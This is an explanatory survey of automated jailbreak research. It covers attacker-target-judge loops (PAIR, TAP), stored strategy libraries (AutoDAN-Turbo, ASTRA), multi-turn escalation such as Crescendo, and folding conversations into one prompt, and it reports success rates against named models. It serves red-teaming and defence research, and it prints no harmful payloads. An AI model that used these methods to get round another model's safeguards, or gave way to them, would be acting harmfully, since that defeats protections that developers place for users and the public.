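# Automated jailbreaks that combine multi-turn conversation with single-turn strategies

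## What a jailbreak is and how one model attacks another

A jailbreak is input that gets a language model to produce output that its safety training or rules forbid. People wrote the first jailbreaks by hand and shared them online, usually as a single message to paste into a chatbot. Since 2023, researchers have built systems in which one language model writes jailbreaks to use against another. Some now carry out the attack over a whole conversation, choosing at each turn among strategies first devised for single messages. Developers use these systems to find and fix weaknesses in their own models, which is called red teaming. An outsider with a capable model can use the same systems for other purposes.

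### Safety training, rules and refusals

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It learns to do this from an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, and in the process it also acquires abilities that its developer would rather not offer to the public. According to a taxonomy of attacks on AI by NIST (2025), the US standards institute, developers usually then train the model on ideal answers that people have written. Next, people compare answers, a separate model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and further training pushes the language model towards answers that score well.

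Pavlova, Brinkman and colleagues (2024) explain in *Automated Red Teaming with GOAT* that developers pick some of this training data to steer the model away from unsafe answers. The trained model usually recognises a harmful request and declines to carry it out, which is called a refusal. Refusal makes the forbidden answer less likely but does not remove the knowledge behind it. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) put 50 forbidden requests to Llama 2, a model from 2023, 100 times each without a jailbreak. For half of the requests, a language model acting as judge counted at least one reply as a success.

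Safety training is only one layer of defence. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes defences inside the model from defences around it, such as filters that check its input or output. Whoever deploys a model can also add their own rules in a system prompt, a block of instructions that comes before anything the user types.

As a harmless example, a public library might run a chatbot that talks with readers about books, with a system prompt that forbids it to reveal how a novel ends. A reader asks for the ending and gets a polite refusal. If the reader then finds a way of asking that gets the chatbot to reveal the ending, that input is a jailbreak. Unlike the rules most studies test, this one is in the system prompt and the model has had no special training to keep endings secret, but the attack works in much the same way.

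Such attacks are possible partly because the model receives the library's rule and the reader's message as one text, and nothing in the format guarantees that it will follow the rule when the two conflict. NIST adds two explanations for why particular wordings work. Some exploit a conflict between the model's training to follow instructions and its training to refuse. For example, a reader might ask for help with a full plot summary, which the chatbot would normally provide. Other wordings put the request in a form that the model can interpret but that its safety training didn't cover.

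### The loop of attacker, target and judge

An automated attack needs an attacker to write prompts, a target to receive them and a judge to decide whether they worked. Language models fill all three roles in most recent studies, including *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025). The judge reads the target's reply and rates it against the attacker's goal. In simpler set-ups, the judge is a fixed rule, such as a search for stock phrases of refusal.

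An early version of the loop that joins them comes from Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, who named their method PAIR, short for Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement. It runs as follows:

1. The attacker model, which has a goal and instructions about its task, writes a prompt.
2. The target model replies to that prompt.
3. The judge reads the prompt and the reply and returns a score.
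4. If the score shows a failure, the prompt, the reply and the score all go back to the attacker model, which writes a new prompt.

The loop stops when the judge reports a success or the query budget, the number of prompts the attack may send for one goal, runs out. Against the library chatbot, the opening prompt might be a plain question about how the novel ends. The chatbot declines, and the judge marks a failure. With that refusal in its record, the attacker model might write its next request as if it came from a teacher setting exam questions on the last chapter. If the reply reveals that one character dies, a judge that gives grades instead of a yes or no would score it above the flat refusal, and the attacker model could build on that partial answer.

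Models with safety training tend to refuse to help jailbreak other models, so the attacker has to be a model that will comply. Pavlova and colleagues used a model that its developers had trained to be helpful whatever the request. Panfilov and colleagues first trained ordinary open models not to refuse.

A judge can have two jobs. During the attack, the attacker model uses the judge's score to gauge how well its last prompt worked. Afterwards, a judge decides which attacks count as successes. Panfilov and colleagues used different judges for the two jobs so that the one doing the final count had no influence on the attack. The choice of judge can greatly change the measured success rate. If the library chatbot makes up an ending, a judge that looks only for refusals will record a success even though the reader has learned nothing. When Nguyen and colleagues reran PAIR against the open model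 Qwen3-8B, it succeeded on 90% of goals according to keyword matching, but on only 20% according to a judge that also assessed how specific and convincing the reply was.

### What the attacker can see

Most of these attacks assume that the attacker has only an ordinary user's access. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a framework for comparing multi-turn attacks, specifies that the attacker can only send text and receive text back. The attacker has no access to the model's weights (the numbers set by training), the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, any safety filters or the system prompt. Researchers call this a black-box attack. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can calculate how a change to the prompt would shift the output.

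So someone attacking the library chatbot does not know how the library worded its rule, or even that there is one, and a refusal reveals little about what caused it. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2023) had this problem in *MASTERKEY* with the commercial chatbots of the time. The chatbots' makers had not disclosed their defences, and failed attempts got only generic replies about being unable to help. The researchers inferred from response times that Bing Chat and Google's Bard were checking text while they generated it. They acknowledged that this was an approximation, but a tester who sees only text can usually do no better.

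Zhang and colleagues write one step of such a conversation as

$$r_t = M(q_t \mid H_{t-1})$$

where $M$ is the target model, $q_t$ is the prompt at turn $t$ and $r_t$ is the reply. $H_{t-1}$ is the conversation so far, meaning every earlier prompt together with its reply. Once the target has answered, the new pair joins the history, which becomes $H_t$. The vertical bar means "given", and it carries the main point: the reply depends on the prompt and on everything that came before it. "And what does she do then?" means nothing to the library chatbot as an opening message. After a long discussion of the second-to-last chapter, it is a request for the ending.

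In a single-turn attack, $H$ is empty. The attacker model can still keep a long record of the attack, because that record is separate from the target's history. In PAIR, the attacker model keeps every earlier prompt, reply and score, while the target answers each new prompt without seeing the earlier exchanges. In a multi-turn attack, the target has a history too, but it excludes the attacker model's reasoning and the judge's scores. Some of the methods that Zhang and colleagues compare can also edit this history by going back to an earlier turn and continuing from there.

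### Counting successes

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of tested goals for which the judge counts a success. If an attacker model tries to extract the endings of 40 novels and gets 10 of them, its ASR is 25%. Each goal counts once, so an ending that took thirty prompts to extract counts the same as one that took a single prompt.

Language models usually pick their words with some randomness, and the same attack can fail once and then work. Many studies therefore report ASR@k, the share of goals for which at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. For $n$ goals $x_1, \dots, x_n$, with $r_{ij}$ standing for what the target produced for goal $i$ on attempt $j$, and with a judge $J$ that returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure,

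$$\mathrm{ASR@}k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\,J(x_i, r_{ij}) = 1 \text{ for some } j \le k\,\right]$$

The bold 1 equals one when the condition in brackets holds and zero otherwise. If ten attempts per novel reveal 22 of the 40 endings, ASR@10 is 55%. ASR@$k$ can rise with $k$ even if the individual attempts don't improve.

Studies define an attempt differently. Pavlova and colleagues count a whole conversation of up to five turns as one attempt, so their ASR@10 allows up to 50 prompts per goal. The ASR@25 of Panfilov and colleagues takes the best result from up to 25 steps within one attack. Two figures with the same $k$ may therefore reflect quite different amounts of effort, so it helps to check each study's definition before comparing them.

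The International AI Safety Report (2025) found that sophisticated attackers succeeded against leading models around half the time when they had ten attempts. It also noted falling success rates for prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions that override the developer's. Some evaluators have moved away from percentages. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the safety research organisation FAR.AI, ranked four leading models by what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak each one reliably.

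### The standard sets of forbidden requests

A success rate also depends on which goals the researchers chose, and most studies draw on one of a few public collections.

- **AdvBench** is a set of about 500 harmful instructions that Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced, and it repeats itself, with 24 requests for bomb-making instructions alone.
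- **HarmBench**, from Mazeika and colleagues, has 510 harmful behaviours in seven subject areas, 400 of them in text only and 110 with an image.
- **JailbreakBench**, from Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, pairs each of 100 kinds of misuse with a harmless request on the same topic, which shows whether a model refuses too much.
- **StrongREJECT**, from Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, combines 313 forbidden questions with a grader that gives no credit for a reply that is merely willing and contains nothing useful.

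The collections overlap. In JailbreakBench, 18% of the behaviours come from AdvBench and another 27% from HarmBench and a related competition. Researchers also tend to run only part of a set. Zhang and colleagues used 159 behaviours from HarmBench, and Panfilov and colleagues used the first 50.

### From handwritten prompts to PAIR and TAP

People found the early jailbreaks by trial and error. By mid-2023, jailbreaks that worked on one company's chatbot often failed on another's. Deng and colleagues collected 85 from a website and earlier research and tested them on four commercial chatbots. They worked on OpenAI's models but rarely on Bard and Bing Chat. The average success rate was 7.33%, compared with 21.58% for prompts generated by a language model that the team had trained on jailbreaks.

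In the same month, Zou and colleagues automated the search very differently. Their program used the weights of open models to find a string of tokens that, when added to the end of a forbidden request, made the model likely to begin its answer by agreeing. This required white-box access and an enormous amount of computation, and the strings were easy to filter out because they typically read as gibberish.

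PAIR, introduced in October 2023, needed neither access to the target model's weights nor nonsensical token strings. Its attacker model rewrote a request in ordinary language after each refusal. Chao and colleagues ran 30 of these searches in parallel, with up to three prompts each, so PAIR used at most 90 prompts per goal, compared with about 256,000 for the token-string search. On the JailbreakBench goals, PAIR succeeded 48% of the time against the version of GPT-4 then available and 73% against Gemini-Pro, but only 4% against Llama 2 and 0% against Claude 2. Ten of the most popular handwritten templates, which are fixed texts with a slot for the request, averaged 3% on GPT-4 and 17% on Gemini-Pro. The comparison is somewhat favorable to PAIR because each template stayed the same, while PAIR could revise its prompts and try dozens of them.

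Two months later, *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) turned the chain of rewrites into a tree. In its method, TAP, the attacker model writes several variations of a prompt at once. An evaluator model discards the unpromising ones before they reach the target, the target answers the rest, and the attacker writes new variations of only the highest-scoring prompts. PAIR corresponds to a single path through the tree. Against GPT-4, TAP succeeded on 90% of goals with an average of 28.8 prompts, compared with 60% and 37.7 prompts for the best earlier method.

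Mehrotra and colleagues also removed parts of the method to find out what each contributed. Without branching, when the attack tried only one variation per step instead of several, the success rate against GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 48%. Without pruning, the success rate stayed within 12 percentage points of the full method's, but the attack sent nearly twice as many prompts.

These figures are for models that their makers have long since replaced. PAIR and TAP are now used mainly as baselines and as building blocks for newer attacks. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026), for example, builds on TAP. Panfilov and colleagues included both methods in tests of more than 600 attacker-target pairs, some with leading 2025 models as targets, and found that success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. PAIR and TAP are single-turn attacks, however many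 prompts they send, because the target receives each prompt with no conversation history.

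## From fixed templates to strategies in a single prompt

A handwritten jailbreak supplies the whole text, whereas PAIR and TAP leave the attacker model to find a way around each refusal. Other attacks give the attacker model a strategy, such as posing as a teacher, and have it write the text. Multi-turn attacks often use a set of such strategies, many of which come from research on single prompts.

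### Templates, strategies and prompts

A prompt is the exact text that the target model receives. With a template, only the request in the slot changes, so each request yields exactly one prompt:

$$p = T(x)$$

Here $x$ is the goal and $T$ pastes it into the slot. A strategy is only a description of an approach, and an attacker model $A$ has to turn it into a prompt:

$$p \sim A(x, s)$$

The symbol $\sim$ means that the prompt $p$ is one draw from the texts the model could write for goal $x$ with strategy $s$. A second draw will usually give a different text.

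A template for attacking the library chatbot might be a page-long story about an overworked teacher, with a blank for the novel's title. The matching strategy is a one-line instruction to present the request as schoolwork. An attacker model can follow it by writing as a teacher in one attempt and as a parent checking homework in another. The library can block a template it has seen by searching for a distinctive sentence. To block the strategy, it has to recognise schoolwork as a cover story in wordings nobody has used yet, preferably without refusing real teachers.

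Researchers often blur these terms. Deng and colleagues call a template a "jailbreak prompt". Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) do the same in *Don't Listen To Me*, where they define a jailbreak prompt as instructions that a user puts before a separate forbidden question.

In *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran 17 attacks on eight models with 160 forbidden questions. The questions averaged about 15 tokens, and the shortest of the three popular online templates tested averaged about 383, so about 96% of each message was the same every time. That template succeeded on 99% of questions with GPT-3.5 but on none with Llama 3.1, which gave forbidden answers to 39% of the same questions when asked directly. (That rate is high partly because the set includes topics, such as political campaigning, that most models discuss freely.) The template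 itself probably triggers refusals in Llama 3.1.

Varying the text alone does not solve the attacker's problem. Some of the automated methods in the study mutated human templates. They did well against unprotected models, but their prompts were still similar enough to one another for even lightweight filters to stop them. PAIR and TAP need no starting template and avoided the collapse on Llama 3.1, but their success rates of 41% and 43% were barely higher than the rate for asking directly.

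### Weakened and disguised requests

Templates and strategies concern how a prompt is written, which is separate from what it asks for. A weakened request asks for less than the user's real goal. For example, a reader who wants to know how a novel ends might ask the library chatbot who appears in the last chapter, and a complete answer would still leave the ending unknown. Vague requests also count as weakened, because the chatbot can give a helpful reply to "Is it a sad book?" without revealing the plot.

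If the same reader asks for the marking key to an exam question on how the novel ends, the request is disguised, because it asks for the full goal in a framing that hides it. One way to tell the two kinds of request apart is to imagine that the chatbot complies fully and check whether the reader then has the ending.

The harder case is a prompt for the marking key to one narrow exam question, whether the heroine survives the last chapter. The prompt is disguised as exam material but requests only a single fact. If the user only wants to know whether she lives, it is a disguised request for the full goal, but if the user wants the whole ending, it is both disguised and weakened. "Weakened" therefore describes how much a prompt requests relative to the user's goal, while "disguised" describes how the request looks. The target model receives only the prompt, which often doesn't reveal that goal.

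The distinction matters for scoring because a judge that checks only for refusals will count any answer to a weakened request as a success. It also explains why single-turn strategies rely so heavily on disguise, because an attack that asks for only part of the answer has no later turn in which to ask for the rest.

### Three families of single-turn strategies

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) traced jailbreaks to conflicting training objectives and gaps in refusal training, both of which NIST's taxonomy also lists. The published strategies that exploit these weaknesses fall roughly into three families.

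The largest family uses framing, giving the request a purpose or setting that makes answering look helpful, as the marking key does. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) classes claims of an educational or research purpose under the first weakness because they strengthen the model's tendency to help. Fictional settings may also exploit the second weakness if the model's safety training contained few of them.

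Most handwritten jailbreak templates relied on framing. Yu and colleagues gathered 448 templates from forums, code repositories and chat groups and sorted them into five categories. Three of these categories, which together hold 369 templates, are kinds of framing: innocent excuses, role play, and pretending that the model is some other AI. Another 37 templates mixed categories, and these did best, though not by much. On average, 29% of the replies to them were not refusals, compared with 20% for the weakest category. This measure is generous because it counts a reply with no useful content as a success.

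A second family of strategies keeps the request the same but puts it into another language, an encoding or program code, which the model can follow but its safety training may not cover. A library that had tested its chatbot only in English would be exposed to a reader who wrote in Welsh. These strategies need a target that can read the altered text, so more capable models can be more exposed. When Chu and colleagues translated their questions into a language with relatively little text online, the attack succeeded on more than 75% of them with the more capable models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on no more than 21% with any of the other six.

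The third family puts pressure on how the reply begins. Each token of a reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ depends on the tokens before it:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} P(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

If the first few tokens of a response sound like agreement, a refusal is unlikely to follow, because people seldom write a yes and then immediately a no. Wei and colleagues tested this on GPT-4 by replacing an agreeable opening with a neutral greeting, and the model stopped giving forbidden answers. Zou and colleagues designed their token strings to produce an agreeable opening too, but an instruction in ordinary language can do this without access to a model's weights.

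Many real jailbreaks combine families. For example, a role play can supply an innocent purpose and also dictate how the character's first line starts. In 2023, Wei and colleagues built new attacks that exploited the two weaknesses, and these succeeded on all 32 requests in a set drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red teaming. The developers had used examples like these to inform their safety training, but the training didn't generalise far enough to stop the new attacks.

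### Machines that rewrite human attempts

The first systems to automate this work started from templates people had already written. Deng and colleagues trained one such model, MASTERKEY, to reword jailbreak templates. They took human-written templates they had collected, removed references to particular products and had ChatGPT reword them. They then trained Vicuna 13B, an open model, on the originals and the reworded versions. In the last stage, they scored each rewrite by its number of successful jailbreaks across different questions and chatbots, and trained the model on the ranking.

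The special training raised the success rate of Vicuna's rewrites against GPT-3.5 from about 3% to about 44%. Without it, the rewrites did far worse than the human originals, partly because Vicuna sometimes followed the text it was meant to reword. The GPT-3.5 result raises MASTERKEY's overall average considerably, since the success rates against GPT-4, Bard and Bing Chat were all around 14%. Only about a quarter of the generated prompts ever worked, and a small number of them accounted for much of the success. The researchers did not check whether the chatbots' answers were correct.

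MASTERKEY falls between templates and strategies. Each output is still a template that anyone can reuse, but whatever its model learned about why some templates work is in the weights, where nobody can read it, edit it or give it to another attacker model.

In a user study, Yu and colleagues asked 92 people, half of them self-described novices, to get GPT-3.5 to write a believable fake news story, with as many attempts as they liked. Most novices began by asking directly, which never worked. Many then found their own ways to disguise the request, some of which were new to the researchers. Half of the participants could use ChatGPT as an assistant, but this made no statistically significant difference to their best results. One participant passed messages between the assistant and the target so that each refusal shaped the next prompt, which is essentially PAIR's loop carried out by hand.

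The researchers then automated the rewriting, starting from 766 of the participants' failed attempts. An assistant model reworded each failed prompt using three kinds of change that earlier tests had suggested were effective. GPT-3.5 answered the reworded prompt, another language model rated the harm in the answer from 1 to 10, and the cycle repeated for up to 100 interactions. This turned 729 of the 766 failures (95%) into successes. The remaining 37 were one- or two-sentence requests with no story around them.

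The 95% differs from a usual attack success rate because all 766 prompts had the same goal. It shows that many starting points led to one fake news story, but it is little evidence about other requests. A language model's ratings guided the search. The study also gives no figure for sending the same failed prompts 100 times without rewriting them. Some would probably have succeeded by chance, as happened when Nguyen and colleagues repeated plain requests to Llama 2. The target was GPT-3.5, which resisted less well than GPT-4 in the study's tests and is now several generations old. The experiment did establish that, for GPT-3.5, a few mechanical edits were often enough to turn a failed human attempt into a successful one.

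### AutoDAN-Turbo and the stored strategy

Neither rewriter recorded its ideas in a form that another system could use. *AutoDAN-Turbo* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that does. It defines a strategy as any text information that raises the judge's score when added to a prompt, so a program can look for strategies in its own records.

First the attacker model works through a set of requests without any strategies, and the system logs every prompt, reply and score. The system then draws pairs of records from the log. If record $j$ scored higher than record $i$, a summarising model compares the two prompts and describes what the higher-scoring one did differently, giving a name, a short definition and an example. The system stores this entry with the gain in score, $S_j - S_i$.

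The system files each entry under an embedding of the reply that the weaker prompt received. An embedding is a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. When the target refuses a new request, the system looks for entries filed under similar replies and picks those with the largest gains. If one past gain was very large, the attacker model uses that strategy alone. If the gains were moderate, it may combine several strategies. If all the gains were small, it is instructed to avoid those strategies and try something else.

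Suppose the library chatbot refuses to reveal one novel's ending, but gives part of it away when the request mentions an exam. The summarising model might record "appeal to schoolwork" and file it under the flat refusal. The entry then comes up the next time the chatbot refuses in similar words, about a different book. The inference behind the entry is fairly loose, because two prompts can differ in many ways and the summarising model has no sure way to tell which difference mattered. An entry that merely fooled the judge would also meet the definition.

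On HarmBench's 400 text requests, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded 88.5% of the time against the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, compared with 51.7% for the best rival method. Liu and colleagues counted successes with a separate classifier, which makes it less likely that the attacks had only fooled the judge. However, the system made up to 150 tries per request in each round and had practised on the same 400 requests. Liu and colleagues gave the other methods the same number of iterations and reported a drop of less than 4% on requests from other collections. Against Claude 2.1, a version of the system with a smaller attacker model succeeded 1.6% of the time, slightly less than the 2.0% for asking directly.

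AutoDAN-Turbo's 88.5% success rate was measured on one old model, with a much larger prompt budget than later tests allowed. In *JailbreakSkill*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2026) allowed ten prompts per request on HarmBench, and AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on 3.0% of requests with GPT-5.4 and 10.3% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. With thirty prompts, its success rate rose to only 7.0% on GPT-5.4 but to 51.8% on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

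### Is a strategy library still handcrafted?

A sceptic could say that strategy libraries have only moved the handiwork up a level. People used to write the attack text, and now they write the list of ideas. This is a fair description of some systems. Qi, Shao and colleagues, in *MAJIC*, designed a pool of disguises themselves, partly by refining published ones. The automated part decides what to try next, using a table of how often strategy $j$ worked after strategy $i$ had failed:

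$$A_{ij} = \frac{N_{\text{succeed}}(j \mid i)}{N_{\text{fail}}(i)}$$

The system turns these rates into probabilities for the next choice and updates them during the attack. In the team's tests on HarmBench, it succeeded 41.2% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 1.7% for AutoDAN-Turbo, which builds its own library. Other recent systems also start from existing techniques. GOAT gives its attacker model attacks that people had already described, Wen and colleagues begin with 16 skills distilled from earlier work, and *RedDarwin* (2026) begins with 47 published methods.

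Models now add entries themselves, in some cases to a library that starts out empty. AutoDAN-Turbo was an early example. *ASTRA*, by a different team (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), also starts with an empty library, and a model writes an entry after every attempt, including the failures. The system sorts entries into effective, promising and ineffective, and the attacker model uses the ineffective ones as examples of what to avoid. With ten prompts per request, it averaged 80.6% on HarmBench across eight models, but only 36.0% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

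An attacker model that starts with an empty strategy library can still draw on the enormous amount of human writing it was trained on, which is full of persuasion and very likely includes discussions of jailbreaks. The library entry that AutoDAN-Turbo showcases combines an expert's endorsement with testimonials from satisfied users, both common advertising techniques. Adding seven strategies from published papers raised the system's success rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 88.5% to 93.4%, so its own search had evidently missed something useful.

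The sceptic is therefore mostly right about where the ideas come from, but that is a weaker reason for defenders to feel reassured. When a fixed template stops working, someone has to write another, whereas a one-line strategy in a library can be used to generate new wordings for as long as the idea works on the target.

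## What several turns add to an attack

A strategy library helps an attacker model write a single prompt. With several turns, the attacker can also lead up to a request, build on a partial answer or try again after a refusal. Multi-turn attacks usually have higher success rates than single prompts. This may be because the earlier turns change how the target responds to later ones, or only because the attacker gets more chances.

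### Rewriting a prompt and holding a conversation

When PAIR rewrites a prompt, the target doesn't see the earlier attempts. In a conversation it does, and that history can help or hurt the attack. Suppose the library chatbot refuses to reveal an ending, and the attacker model tries again as a teacher setting an exam. With rewriting, the chatbot sees only the teacher's question. In a conversation, it also sees the blunt request and its own refusal, which could make it more likely to refuse again.

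Researchers do not always distinguish multi-turn conversation from rewriting a prompt between attempts. *AutoAdv* (Reddy, Saban and Zagula, 2025) lists both PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo as multi-turn attacks. *PsychJail* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also counts PAIR as multi-turn but classifies AutoDAN-Turbo as single-turn. Someone relying on either list could easily credit conversation with successes that came from rewriting.

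### The argument that turns matter

*SEMA* (2026), which trains a model to write attacks over several turns, describes single-turn attacks as "merely a special case" of multi-turn ones. This is formally true, since an attacker with five turns can stop after one. More importantly, several turns can help an attacker hide their intent. Safety training is most reliable when a single message makes the user's intent plain. If the attacker spreads that intent over several messages that each reveal little, the target may answer them all without recognising their combined purpose.

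*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) gives some support to the claim about safety training. It pointed out that developers mostly tested defences with automated, single-turn attacks. Some of those defences kept the success rate of such attacks in single digits, but people attacking them over several turns succeeded on more than 70% of HarmBench goals. These attacks differed from the automated ones in both the number of turns and the use of human attackers, and the people may just have been better attackers. The evidence supports the idea that hidden intent is a weak point, but a single message can also hide its intent, as the request for a marking key does.

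A conversation can spread an attacker's intent over several questions. A reader could ask the library chatbot who attends the wedding in the last chapter, then whether the heroine's brother is there, then who gives the speech. Each question is a weakened request, and the answers together may give away the ending. Many multi-turn attacks don't spread intent out this way, though. In an earlier version of *AutoAdv*, Reddy, Zagula and Saban (2025) instructed their attacker model to keep asking for everything it originally wanted in each follow-up, only in a new framing. Each follow-up is then a disguised request for the full goal, so any success the attack has cannot come from breaking the goal into pieces.

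It is harder to tell whether the target model misses the attacker's intent. Its input includes the whole conversation at every turn, so it would have to fail to connect the messages, or treat the next answer as a natural continuation of its earlier ones. A separate filter that checks one message at a time is at a greater disadvantage, because its input never contains the pattern.

### Gradual escalation, scripted or responsive

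The best-known method of this type is Crescendo, which Russinovich, Salem and Eldan introduced in 2024. As Reddy and colleagues describe it, Crescendo begins with harmless prompts and escalates gradually, using what the target has already said. A reader might ask the library chatbot about the novel's themes and then about how the heroine changes. If the chatbot mentions that she finally makes peace with someone, the reader can ask what that involves. Each request goes only slightly further than the last, and the reader can use the chatbot's own words to justify it. An agreeable opening makes a refusal less likely within a single reply, and a run of helpful answers may also make a refusal less likely in later replies.

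Crescendo depends on reading the replies, but an attacker can also write the whole conversation in advance. With $A$ for the attacker model, $x$ for the goal and $H_{t-1}$ for the conversation so far, the two approaches are

$$(q_1, \dots, q_n) \sim A(x) \qquad \text{and} \qquad q_t \sim A(x, H_{t-1})$$

The attacker on the left draws all $n$ prompts at once from the goal alone, while the one on the right draws each prompt after reading the latest reply. The target receives the conversation history in both cases. If the library chatbot declines to say who the heroine marries, a scripted attack still sends the question about what "he" says at the wedding, whereas a responsive one can back up and try something else.

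In *MultiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the scripted approach to build a benchmark. They trained models to write attacks of two to six prompts, producing 10,389 scripts for 2,665 distinct goals. Scripts are easy to reuse, and they make models easier to compare because every target gets the same prompts. Run once each against GPT-4.1 mini, the scripts succeeded 74.8% of the time according to one judge and 80.4% according to another. The team had kept scripts that already worked on a set of test models, which helps explain the high rates, but an attack can evidently succeed without responding to its target.

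### Evidence that conversations do better

In AutoAdv, a responsive attack, an attacker model disguises a request and, if the attempt fails, reads the reply and writes a follow-up in the same conversation. In the first version of the paper, Reddy and colleagues reported success rates against Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, of 35% with one turn and 86% with up to five.

Five turns was a limit, and each conversation stopped at its first success. Raising the limit could therefore only add successes. If every turn were an independent attempt with a 35% chance of working on any goal, five turns would give

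$$1 - (1 - 0.35)^5 \approx 0.88$$

or 88%, slightly more than AutoAdv achieved. Real goals differ in difficulty, and an attacker that keeps retrying the hard ones will mostly keep failing, so plain retries would probably fall short of this figure. Still, the 51-point gain is no larger than retries could produce in principle.

The gain was also much smaller in the later version of the paper, where Reddy and colleagues reported a 95% success rate within six turns on the same model, an improvement of 24% over a single turn. The later turns helped much less than the early ones. The first prompt had become much better, so the follow-ups had less to add. Removing a handful of human-written example attacks from the attacker model's instructions cut the six-turn rate to 78%, so those examples mattered nearly as much as the extra turns. The judge was also lenient, because its scoring formula counted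 any reply that was not a refusal as a success unless it got the lowest possible marks for both persuasiveness and detail.

Song and colleagues compared single-turn and multi-turn attacks on the same goals, so neither kind had easier requests. The multi-turn attacks succeeded more often, and their lead grew with the number of turns. In the five categories of request where single-turn attacks had done worst, six-turn conversations raised the success rate by as much as 44.8%.

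However, a different model wrote the single-turn prompts, so some of the gap may come from differences in writing quality. Picking the categories with the lowest single-turn rates also tends to exaggerate the difference, because some of those rates will have been low by chance. The success rates also depend heavily on the judge. For one run of the scripts against a 7B DeepSeek model, the success rate was 83.3% according to one judge and 26.6% according to the other.

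The broadest comparison is *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a paper from the networking company Cisco. It tested 15 closed models with 2,006 single prompts each and 6,986 multi-turn attacks in total. Single-turn success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91%, and multi-turn rates from 7.89% to 88.30%. The table gives the figures for nine of the models.

| Target model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR |
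|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |

In single-turn tests, GPT-5.4 failed about as often as Claude Opus 4.5 and much less often than Nova 2 Lite. Over several turns, it failed more than twice as often as Claude Opus 4.5 and about three times as often as Nova 2 Lite. Cisco's earlier report on open-weight models found a more uniform pattern. According to Computer Weekly's *Popular LLMs dangerously vulnerable to iterative attacks, says Cisco*, multi-turn rates in that report ranged from 25.86% to 92.78%, between two and ten times the single-turn rates.

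The three Amazon models are an exception to the idea that conversation wears down a model's defences. Cisco chose its single-turn prompts partly for their high success rates, and these may have suited the Amazon models better than the multi-turn attacker's prompts did. Conley and Chang call their design "comparative rather than causal", and the two kinds of test do differ in more than the number of turns. A single-turn prompt got only one reply, while the multi-turn attacker could adapt and try again.

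The choice of multi-turn strategy affected the success rate less than the choice of target model. Across all 15 models, Crescendo-style escalation had the lowest success rate of the five strategy families, at 20.04%, and role play, which is common in single-turn jailbreaks, had the highest, at 29.89%.

### Evidence that one turn is often enough

If a target fails because the intent is spread over time, then putting the whole conversation into one message should make the attack weaker. Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *One-Shot is Enough*, tried this with the 537 successful human conversations that Li and colleagues had collected. Their method, M2S (multi-turn to single-turn), copies the attacker's messages in order into a fixed layout, such as a numbered list, and leaves out the target's replies, so that the target model $M$ receives all $n$ messages at once:

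$$r = M(q_1, q_2, \dots, q_n)$$

They tried three layouts on each conversation. The table gives the range of success rates for the individual layouts, then the success rate when counting the best of the three results for each conversation.

| Target model | Original conversation | One folded layout | Best of three layouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5% | 68.2–85.8% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.5% | 83.2–88.6% | 95.5% |
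| Llama 3 70B | 67.0% | 59.2–63.1% | 70.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.1% | 86.8–88.8% | 95.9% |

The last column overstates how well the folded prompts do against the conversations, because they get three tries and the conversation gets one. With each layout counted separately, folding helped on Mistral 7B, hurt on Llama 3 70B and had mixed effects on the two GPT models. The conversations also kept an advantage in quality on some targets. On GPT-4o mini, they drew a reply with the maximum harmfulness score 31.7% of the time, compared with 22.9% for the best layout. Some tactics, such as getting the target to continue from its own refusal, lost their effectiveness without real turns.

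Even so, the attacks still worked after folding, which counts against the idea that targets lose track of intent because it arrives slowly. But folding keeps some of the gradual build-up. The layouts tell the target to answer every item in order, and each part of its reply depends on the parts before it, so its earlier answers are already in the text when it reaches the last and most revealing question. Folding does remove the attacker's chance to react to those answers.

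The results for separate filters do support the argument about turns, because collecting the attack in one prompt made it somewhat easier to catch. Ha and colleagues ran the same inputs through Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. It rated 66.1% of the original conversations safe, but only 56.6% to 58.5% of the folded prompts, depending on the layout.

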